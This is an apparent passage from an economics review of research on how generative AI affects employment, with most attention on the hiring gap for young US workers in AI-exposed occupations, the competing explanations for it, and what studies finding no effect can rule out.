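National employment counts everyone, so effects shared by exposed and unexposed workers do not cancel out, but it is harder to estimate what employment would have been without AI. Wolf notes that for most changes in consumer and business spending, economists cannot find national variation that is unrelated to the rest of the economy, which is why they turned to comparing households and firms. The same problem arises with AI. Generative AI spread as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and as hiring returned to normal after the pandemic, so the three effects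 are hard to separate in national data. An effect as small as the Goldman Sachs estimate also could not be distinguished from ordinary quarterly swings in employment.

Comparing countries includes the effects that spread within each one, such as cheaper goods and extra household spending. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in different countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers.

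There are too few countries to estimate the effect of AI on total employment reliably by comparing them. Suppose that 20 similar countries differ in their five-year employment growth by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison of ten early adopters with ten late ones would have a standard error of about 1.3 points and could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 2.7 points. Countries also affect one another. If firms in an early-adopting country win export orders from a late adopter, the first country's gain is partly the second's loss, and the comparison counts both. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025), a review from October, includes evidence on AI and employment from only two countries outside the United States, Britain and Denmark.

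Economists can estimate some of the missing effect from how economies have responded to other shocks. Wolf does this for changes in private spending, using the fiscal multiplier, which is how much national output rises when the government spends one more dollar. He shows that, under certain conditions, the rest of the economy responds to a dollar of private spending as it does to a dollar of government spending. Economists have many estimates of the multiplier from national data, and a value near 1 implies that the missing effect is close to zero. For example, if laid-off workers cut their spending by $10 billion, output would fall by about $10 billion, because any further gains and losses elsewhere would roughly cancel out.

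This method could help estimate the parts of AI's effect that work through spending, such as data centre construction or reduced purchases by people without jobs. It would not cover prices falling when firms produce more cheaply, or displaced workers moving into other occupations, because a change in government spending causes neither. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a statistical method that estimates common and individual effects together. They apply it to government spending and stock market wealth, which have risen and fallen many times. AI use has so far mostly risen, so their method would have less variation to work with.

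A rough calculation for the invented country shows how much the national effect depends on the response of employment to national income. AI must raise employment in the comparison group by 1.5 percent to offset the −3 estimate. At Autor and Salomons' rate of 0.6 percent more employment for each extra 1 percent of national value added, AI would have to raise national income by 2.5 percent. If AI raised income by the 1.1 to 1.6 percent that Acemoglu forecasts over ten years, employment in the comparison group would rise by 0.7 to 1.0 percent, and the country would have 0.5 to 0.8 percent fewer jobs. If AI raised income by 5 percent, the country would have 1.5 percent more jobs. The rate of 0.6 may also be too high. If it were 0.3, even a 5 percent rise in income would only just replace the lost jobs.

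## Young workers in AI-exposed occupations and the competing explanations

Comparing exposed and unexposed workers cannot establish AI's national effect, but it can help show whether AI has begun to change who gets hired. The most discussed gap between the two groups concerns Americans in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure it with payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for employers of more than 26 million US workers. The August 2026 revision of their paper follows firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sort occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

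### The 19 percent gap

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If both groups started at 100, the exposed group is now at 89 and the other at 110. The exposed group is 21 points behind, which is 19 percent of the level it would have reached by keeping pace:

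1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 0.19

Much of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. For every 1,000 young workers employed in November 2022, about 570 were in exposed occupations and 430 in the rest. By June 2026 these numbers were about 507 and 473. The exposed occupations had 120 fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others, but they lost only 63. The age group as a whole lost 20.

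Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Total employment at the sampled firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

The employment gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because young people in exposed occupations became more likely to lose their jobs. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, became less common, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed, in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, reach a similar conclusion from a national household survey. The main change they find is that fewer people move directly from outside the workforce into an exposed job.

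AI could plausibly affect the youngest workers first because formal education teaches written knowledge, such as accounting rules, and language models have learned from the same kind of text. Experienced workers also know things they learned only on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment among young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they use it mainly for assistance. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

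Exposure scores may still reflect other differences between occupations. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as possibilities. To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in some respect other than exposure. The table gives the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records back to 2018.

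| Held constant | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

### Interest rates

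The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and they could have hurt office jobs more than others.

The table suggests that rising interest rates did not cause the gap. Exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, because construction is highly sensitive and has little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so they may not reflect how the steep rises of 2022 affected office work.

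*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, about 3 of the 12 points, but finds no evidence that it explains the rapid fall in hiring.

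Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, give interest rates a much larger role. They use unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation claims benefits in a given month. Relative to other occupations, claims in exposed occupations were higher after ChatGPT's release than before it, and the difference looks large when they ignore monetary policy. When they allow exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate, exposure has no significant further effect after the release.

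Interest rates rose steeply only once in these years and then stayed high. A statistical model therefore has little besides the eight months between the rate rise and ChatGPT's release to separate their effects. The records also cover workers of all ages and omit most graduates looking for a first job, because people who have never worked can rarely claim unemployment benefits. The result is therefore better evidence about exposed workers in general than about the gap among the young.

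In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued that interest rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Later data support them, because the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026 by their measure. Interest rates probably explain some of the gap, but Tucker's upper limit is a quarter.

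### The correction after the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A tax change may have added to the fall by requiring US firms, from 2022, to spread deductions for research spending, including developers' pay, over five years.

The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop all computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they drop technology firms instead. Conditions in the technology sector are therefore not the whole explanation.

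Young employment in exposed occupations has fallen below its level before the boom. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had undone the boom by about November 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points.

Overhiring is still a possible explanation. A firm that hired too many graduates in 2021 now has too many people with five years' experience, and because few people are leaving their jobs, it may need no newcomers for some time. But to explain the pattern, this would have to be happening well beyond the technology sector.

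A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, since they depend more on new hiring. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of their worsening labor market position between April 2023 and December 2025 to an overall fall in job openings, and a meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly among new graduates.

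The slowdown could produce a gap between more and less exposed jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would particularly affect 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which this explanation accounts for less well.

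### Remote work and offshoring

Employers may avoid hiring beginners into teams that seldom meet because it is "more difficult to teach them the requisite skills from afar", as New York Fed economists write in a paper quoted in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026). According to LAist, the economists found that remote work explained much more of the differences in unemployment among graduates in 2022–2024 than AI exposure did, although one of them, Harrington, warned that this could change.

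Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) makes the broadest case for remote work as a competing explanation. They use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are also those where remote work spread most, so a study that measures only AI exposure or only remote work will attribute the effects of both to the one it measures. When they account for remote work, the link between AI exposure and hiring becomes much weaker.

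The same adjustment narrows the gap only slightly in the ADP data, from 17.9 to 15.2 points at most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. The two datasets differ in coverage and in how they identify beginners. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and a software company's estimate of how senior each job is, while the ADP records contain each worker's age.

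Neither study can separate the two causes cleanly, because few occupations have one trait without the other. The least exposed fifth of occupations includes only two that people can do from home. The most informative cases are exposed jobs done mostly on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists. In jobs of this kind, employment of young workers also grew more slowly where exposure was higher. Remote work cannot easily explain this, and neither can offshoring, since a firm can rarely move a reception desk abroad. But these jobs are a small part of the exposed group, so remote work or offshoring could still account for some of the decline elsewhere.

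Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that firms that had adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If a firm put its instructions and records online for remote staff and an AI system could then use them, part of the employment effect would be due to both.

### What controlling for education removes

Education is the only control that changes the gap greatly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the larger group of firms with records back to 2021, it falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

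What this means depends on why graduate jobs did badly. The following invented figures show changes in young employment in three kinds of occupation.

| Occupations | Change in young employment |
|---|---|
| Graduate jobs with high AI exposure | −18% |
| Graduate jobs with low AI exposure | −9% |
| Non-graduate jobs with low AI exposure | 0 |

Comparing the top row with the bottom one gives a gap of 18 points. Comparing graduate jobs only with other graduate jobs gives 9.

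Suppose school closures left recent graduates less well prepared, and that this cut their employment by 9 percent in every graduate job. AI is then responsible for the other 9 points, and comparing graduate jobs with each other gives the right answer. Now suppose AI has reduced the value of everything people learn at college, including in jobs with a low exposure score. AI is then responsible for all 18 points, and controlling for education removes half of its effect. The figures in the table are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can show which is true.

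Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education control as the ends of a range. That is reasonable for these two explanations, but if others also contribute, the true figure could be below the lower end.

Evidence from occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree suggests that education is not the whole explanation. In these occupations, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. School closures might have affected these workers too, but it is less obvious why they would have hurt office clerks more than warehouse staff.

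Frank and colleagues offer evidence against the idea that AI has devalued college learning. They compared three million course syllabuses with descriptions of work tasks to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered skills that language models have. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this education found their first jobs slightly sooner and earned slightly more when they entered highly exposed occupations. However, students choose their own courses, so these graduates may have differed in other ways, and the most recent syllabuses are from 2017.

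### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Several declines started before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it cannot have started them. Frank and colleagues find that unemployment claims in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after the release. A few states are exceptions, including California and Washington, where claims in computer occupations also rose after the release.

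They also used millions of LinkedIn profiles to follow graduates into their first jobs. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than the classes of 2013–2020 to get highly exposed jobs, and the gap predated ChatGPT. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs, which points to a weaker market for graduates in general. Lambert and Schindler's data show the same timing. As Deming notes in forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released.

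These findings rule out ChatGPT as the cause of the early decline but leave the cause of the later one uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed occupations were losing ground from mid-2020, but find that by November 2022 the loss had only cancelled the pandemic gain. Nobody can observe whether the decline would have stopped at that point without AI, and a researcher who extends the earlier trend will get a very different answer from one who assumes a return to the 2019 position.

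It is also unclear when the decline began after ChatGPT's release. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline becomes statistically detectable only in 2024. In the Current Population Survey, the national household survey, it appears later still. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that young workers in exposed occupations were only about 2 percent behind up to June 2025 but 12 percent behind from July 2025 to September 2026. AI explains a late decline better than an early one, since firms needed time to adopt the tools and the tools kept improving. But when Meng and Chen give equal weight to every combination of state and occupation, the later gap shrinks to 2 percent and is not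 statistically significant.

Tucker, by contrast, finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when very few firms were using it. One explanation is that employers acted on what they expected AI to do. If a firm expects software to take over a junior post in two years, it may leave the post unfilled now, because dismissing someone later is costly. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) model this argument formally in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, but they acknowledge that their data cannot test it. An experiment that Frank and colleagues cite counts against this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much work it could automate, but they did not change their hiring plans.

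### Similar gaps after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen ask whether the same gap appeared before generative AI existed. They rate industries by their exposure to GPT-4, then apply the ratings to employment after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and in the recent period. To measure the gap, they compare young workers' employment in exposed industries with young workers' employment in other industries, then subtract the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. The figures below cover the 21 states with complete data and are converted from logarithms to percentages.

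| Change in employment | 2001 recession and after | 2008–2009 recession and after | Recent period, to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Gap | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The three gaps are nearly the same size. Industries now ranked as exposed to AI evidently cut back on young workers in earlier slumps too, so a gap of 16 percent is not by itself evidence of an effect from AI.

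The current period differs because it has no recession. Meng and Chen calculated the same gap for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that did not overlap with the 2007–2009 recession, and nearly all the results were between −8 and +9 percent. Young workers in exposed industries have therefore done as badly as after a recession while employment elsewhere was growing. Either AI or a hiring freeze that spared existing staff could have caused this, and Meng and Chen cannot tell which did.

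The contrast between young and old workers is also less clear in the industry data. Employment of 35- to 44-year-olds grew by about 5 percent less in exposed industries than in others, whereas the ADP records show no consistent gap between exposed and other occupations for this age group. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure ratings at random among industries in the same broad sector, about one shuffle in eight gave a gap at least as large as the actual one. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between sectors, such as finance and hospitality, though Tucker finds the link between exposure and lower youth employment in most sectors.

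### Who is in the payroll sample

The size of the gap also depends on whose jobs the ADP records cover. The sampled firms are larger than the average US firm, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. The panel includes only firms that stayed in the records throughout, so it leaves out those that failed or changed payroll provider. Employment in the panel grew by 6.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for all US payrolls. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment falls by 3.7 percent, though they report a similar pattern by age and exposure.

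About 30 percent of the records have no job title. The researchers fill many of these gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. With this method, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent, and without it by 8 percent. Employment therefore fell either way, but a third of the larger estimate depends on filling the gaps.

Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the relative change was only −2.2 points, with a plausible range from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree in education, health and public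 administration, where young employment in exposed occupations did slightly worse than in other occupations in the ADP data but much better in the survey.

Part of the disagreement may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed its immigration estimates, which changed the weight it gives each respondent. Without those weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still far below the ADP figure.

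If young people who would once have joined a large company now work for a hospital or a small new business, the ADP sample shows a loss of jobs even though total employment has not fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned about this and warn against applying their figures to the whole economy.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms that have adopted generative AI with firms that have not, rather than relying mainly on exposure scores. They use LinkedIn profiles and job adverts for more than 280,000 US firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which accounted for 3.7 percent of the firms and about 16 percent of the jobs.

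Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and in the May 2026 version of the paper it was about 9 percent lower than at other firms after six quarters. Senior employment showed no such break. As in the payroll data, the fall came mainly from reduced hiring. Adopters also became less likely to include AI-exposed tasks in adverts for junior jobs, which links the decline to those tasks.

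This comparison controls for some of the competing explanations, including anything that affects a whole firm in a given quarter, such as falling sales, and shocks that hit juniors across an industry. Hosseini and Lichtinger also find no sign that junior jobs at adopters respond more strongly to changes in monetary policy. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a company that is already reorganising to use fewer juniors may be more likely to advertise for AI specialists. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in these data began to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022. Some firms use AI without advertising for specialists and so count as non-adopters, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

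Results from other countries are mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. A Danish study of workplaces that adopted AI found no such decline among early-career workers.

Meng and Chen cite evidence that French employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts for highly exposed jobs, but that these contracts also ended less often. The French Treasury sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect.

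### If AI is the cause

Even if AI caused the whole gap in the payroll data, and employers were hiring fewer beginners for exposed jobs as a result, total employment could have risen or fallen. Suppose the household goods firm planned to recruit ten graduates for its accounts department but, because of AI, recruits four. If it leaves the other six posts empty, it employs six fewer people than planned. If it hires six experienced accountants instead, employment is the same as planned, and if AI lets the firm grow and it hires eight, employment is two higher. Graduate hiring is six lower than planned in all three cases.

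The ADP figures give a rough upper limit on the direct loss. The shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is about 120 jobs for every 1,000 that their age group had in November 2022. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. This assumes that AI did not affect young people in less exposed occupations. If some of them are graduates who would otherwise have had exposed jobs, the true loss is smaller.

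A 1.3 percent increase in everyone else's employment would make up for the whole shortfall. Employment in most older age groups has grown by several times that much since 2022, and nobody knows how much of the growth is due to AI. If AI raised older workers' employment equally in exposed and unexposed occupations, comparing the two would miss the increase.

There is some evidence from pay that employers now prefer experience. According to Fortune (2026), Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed found that the extra pay workers get for experience has been rising in exposed occupations. Davis reasons that if AI were simply automating jobs, both wages and employment should fall. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay by age or exposure. Their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

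A preference for experienced workers could reduce employment later even if it has no net effect now. If firms recruit few beginner accountants for ten years, there will be fewer experienced accountants to hire. Lambert and Schindler warn, in a passage that Axios quotes, that a persistent contraction "hollows out the pipeline of future experienced workers". Firms might respond by paying more for the experienced people who remain, by training beginners again, or by giving more of the work to AI.

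## What studies that find no effect of AI can rule out

The 19 percent gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among young workers is unusual. Most studies of generative AI find no clear effect on employment, pay or layoffs. Either AI has changed little, or the data are too imprecise to show what it has changed. The plausible range around an estimate helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose two studies both estimate an effect of zero. If the range in one runs from a 1 percent fall in employment to a 1 percent rise, a large effect is very unlikely. A range from an 8 percent fall to an 8 percent rise in the other would leave a large effect in either direction possible.

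### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

An exposure score measures what AI could do in an occupation, not who uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they used it. Their survey, in late 2024, covered 11 Danish occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. The researchers then used official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation to follow them from before ChatGPT's release until December 2024.

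About 43 percent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and 6 percent banned them. Within an occupation, the firm characteristics in the official records explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement. This helps the comparison because it means otherwise similar firms made different choices.

Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects of chatbots on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9 percent where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent where it did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The difference disappears in a comparison of changes in pay since then. The result is the same for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. The confidence intervals for single occupations are much wider.

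Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots stayed within 2 percent of the path of hours at other workplaces. Jobs for early-career workers declined in several of the exposed occupations, as in the United States, but they declined no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. Early-career workers made up about 8 percent of staff, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard can exclude an extra fall of more than 0.33 points at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even if all of these workplaces, which were 43 percent of the total, had an extra fall that large, chatbots would explain 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the decline.

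In the survey, about 85 percent of users moved the time they saved to other tasks. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17 percent where employers promoted them. Many of these tasks involve drafting with AI, checking what it produces or fitting it into the firm's systems. One in ten teachers who had never used chatbots also reported extra work because of them, mostly dealing with pupils who had.

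These new tasks resemble the reinstatement effect, but they are part of existing jobs. The survey also counts the people who do them rather than the hours spent on them. Someone who spends ten minutes a week checking AI drafts counts the same as someone who spends two days, so the survey can't be used to compare the new work with the time saved.

One outcome in the official records did change. By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, especially into IT support. This suggests the method can detect moderate effects. But chatbots may not have caused the moves, because people who have just started an unfamiliar job may find a chatbot more useful.

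### American firms that pay for AI

SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs* cites a more optimistic study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), which found that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted enterprise AI. The study covers 21,559 US firms and combines data from Ramp, which processes company card payments and bills, and Revelio Labs, which estimates firms' staff numbers from online profiles. Two of the researchers work at Ramp and the third works at Revelio Labs. A firm counts as an adopter once it has paid AI suppliers at least $100 a month for three months in a row.

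The 10 percent gain applies only to the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, about $34 a month on average. The other adopters spent about $3 and had no detectable change (the estimate was −0.6 percent). The heavy spenders were also smaller, averaging 27 employees against 193 at the other adopters, so a 10 percent gain at a heavy spender of average size is fewer than three people.

The heavy spenders had about 44,000 employees in total, and the other adopters had about 768,000. If each group's average percentage change applied to every firm in it, the heavy spenders would have gained about 4,500 jobs and the other adopters would have lost about 4,600. The loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its plausible range is from about 28,000 jobs lost to 20,000 gained. The data therefore do not show whether adopters as a whole employ more people because of AI.

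It is also doubtful that AI caused all of the growth at the heavy spenders, because even they spent little on it relative to salaries. Kharazian and colleagues estimate that these firms were about 2 percent larger after three months, and about 32 percent larger after 18 months, than they would otherwise have been. Yet $34 a month is only 0.3 percent of the average salary at these firms, which is about $126,000.

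A more likely explanation is that firms buy AI when they are about to expand. Among all adopters, 34 percent had venture capital backing, compared with 10 percent of firms that never adopted. A start-up that raises money in March may buy AI tools in April and hire 20 people by the summer, and it would have hired most of them without the tools. Because adopters were already growing faster, Kharazian and colleagues compare them with firms that adopted later. This makes the two groups more alike but does not solve the timing problem, because the later adopters may not have raised their money yet. In 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, the heavy spenders already differed significantly from the comparison group. The gain is statistically significant in only one sector, information, which includes software and internet firms.

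### Three ways to identify an adopter

Hosseini and Lichtinger, discussed in the previous section, found fewer junior jobs at American firms that adopted AI. Their study and the two above give three answers to the same question.

| Study | What counts as adoption | Junior jobs at adopters, relative to other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers say that their employer encourages chatbots | No change in their share of staff, to within 0.33 points |
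| Hosseini and Lichtinger | The firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work | About 9% fewer after six quarters |
| Kharazian and colleagues | The firm pays AI suppliers, and is in the top third by spending per employee | About 12% more, on average over two years |

The studies may disagree partly because each measure of adoption selects different firms. A company that advertises for AI specialists may be reorganising, while one that suddenly spends heavily on AI may be a start-up with new money. Encouraging staff to use AI costs a firm almost nothing, so it may be a poor guide to the firm's plans for them. The studies also differ in country, period and definition of a junior job, and these differences could contribute to the disagreement.

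Surveys disagree even about how many firms have adopted AI. The Census Bureau estimates about 20 percent, according to SIEPR, while the Atlanta Fed (2026) puts the figure at 78 percent, based on a survey of executives. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the figure rises when a survey gives them more weight.

Poor measurement of who uses AI can also hide a real effect. In Denmark, 76 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work where the employer encouraged it, but so had 41 percent where the employer did nothing to promote it. Suppose a workplace would need 4 percent fewer staff if everyone used chatbots, and that the effect is proportional to the share of workers who do. Workplaces that encouraged use would then cut staff by 3.0 percent and the others by 1.6 percent, a difference of only 1.4 percentage points. By the same reasoning, if a study of such workplaces rules out a difference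 larger than 2 points, it rules out only effects of universal use larger than about 6 percent.

Employers may also change their hiring before they adopt AI. The executives in the Atlanta Fed survey reported little effect on employment so far but expected AI to lower headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. If one firm hires eight graduates instead of ten because it uses AI, and a rival does the same because it expects to use AI soon, comparing the two firms shows no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. They also mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline in early-career jobs.

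Adopters can also contaminate the comparison group, for instance by recruiting its staff. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects are negligible in Denmark. In their model, adopters affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes, and they find that neither did. The 11 occupations also kept a stable share of about 20 percent of the country's hours and earnings, and 99.5 percent of the non-users surveyed said AI had not affected their pay. This is good evidence against large spillovers, but a moderate one could go undetected if it happened to match the direct effect. If adopters cut 2 percent of their staff and took enough customers from rivals to make them cut 2 percent as well, the comparison would show no effect, and the 11 occupations' share of hours would fall only from 20 to about 19.7 percent. The argument also does not cover anticipation, since a firm can freeze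 hiring in anticipation of AI without any adopter nearby.

### How large an effect the data could show

Even a perfect comparison would need to be precise enough to detect an effect of the size that AI could plausibly have had. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen estimate that size from how much people use AI. In surveys taken between late 2024 and mid-2026, Americans aged 18 to 64 with a job used generative AI for between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of the time they worked, and estimated that it saved them between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their total hours.

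If employers turned every saved hour into a job cut, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, employment would be about 1.4 to 2.2 percent lower. In a country with some 160 million workers, that is between 2 and 3.5 million jobs, but a percentage change that small is hard to detect in a statistical comparison.

Meng and Chen test whether the data exclude this possibility. They start from a tracker from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, that compares employment in more and less exposed occupations. Its published estimate runs to the first quarter of 2026 and measures the average occupation's share of total employment. Meng and Chen put the plausible range at about ±0.008 percentage points. The estimate is less precise than it looks because the average occupation is small. If there are 500 occupations, the average one has only 0.2 percent of all jobs, so 0.008 points is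 4 percent of its employment.

Because the published figures are hard to convert exactly, Meng and Chen re-estimated the comparison using the national household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3 percent more in the more exposed occupations than in the others, with a plausible range from −5.0 to +7.6 percent.

At the dates this comparison covers, workers saved about 36 hours for every 100 hours they spent using AI, so full conversion means a response of 0.36. Meng and Chen assume that AI use is proportional to an occupation's exposure score. With that assumption, their figures imply that the share of time spent using AI is about 12.8 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the others. Full conversion would therefore reduce employment in the exposed group by 12.8 × 0.36 = 4.6 percent relative to the other group. The range extends slightly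 past this, to −5.0 percent, which corresponds to a response of 0.39.

The survey data are consistent with AI having eliminated no jobs, and also with employers having turned all the time AI saved into job cuts, but not with much heavier losses. If exposed occupations had lost twice as many jobs as the saved time could explain, the gap would be about 9 percent, well outside the range.

This conclusion assumes that every occupation responds to an hour of AI use in the same way, that employment trends with other causes are unrelated to exposure, and that AI does not affect the comparison group. Meng and Chen also made several choices, such as which occupations to include, after seeing the results. A small technical change can reverse the finding. An earlier version of one test, which removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, appeared to exclude full conversion, but it no longer did when they increased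 the number of random draws in the simulation from 499 to nearly two million.

The assumption about AI use matters most. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI use rises with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as Meng and Chen's main calculation assumes, although that estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of individual occupations, full conversion would reduce employment in the exposed group by only about 1 percent relative to the others, an effect far too small for the data to detect.

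More data of the same kind would not help much. Meng and Chen also examine 686 occupations in a government survey of employers, and find that the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent for the result to rule out full conversion. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of occupations, that would take four to eight times as many occupations, which is more than the economy has.

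The Danish results are more informative about early-career jobs. Encouragement from employers raised the share of workers who had used chatbots by about 35 percentage points, and users said they saved about 3 percent of their time, so workplaces that encouraged use saved about 1 percent more of their hours than others. Humlum and Vestergaard cannot rule out a 1 percent loss of total hours, because they exclude only losses above 2 percent. But if employers had taken the whole 1 percent out of early-career jobs, those workers' share of staff would have fallen from 8 to about 7.1 percent, and the study rules out a fall of more than 0.33 points. Meng and Chen calculate that at most about a third of the saved time could have become early-career job cuts. The calculation assumes that the extra users saved as much time as the average user, and it would miss cuts that non-adopters made in anticipation.

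### Unemployment, layoffs and job adverts

Several other studies report no effect of AI on unemployment or layoffs. The table gives the most recent estimates, with the Budget Lab comparison for reference.

| Outcome | Period | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in more exposed occupations, relative to others (Budget Lab comparison, re-estimated) | Early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% |
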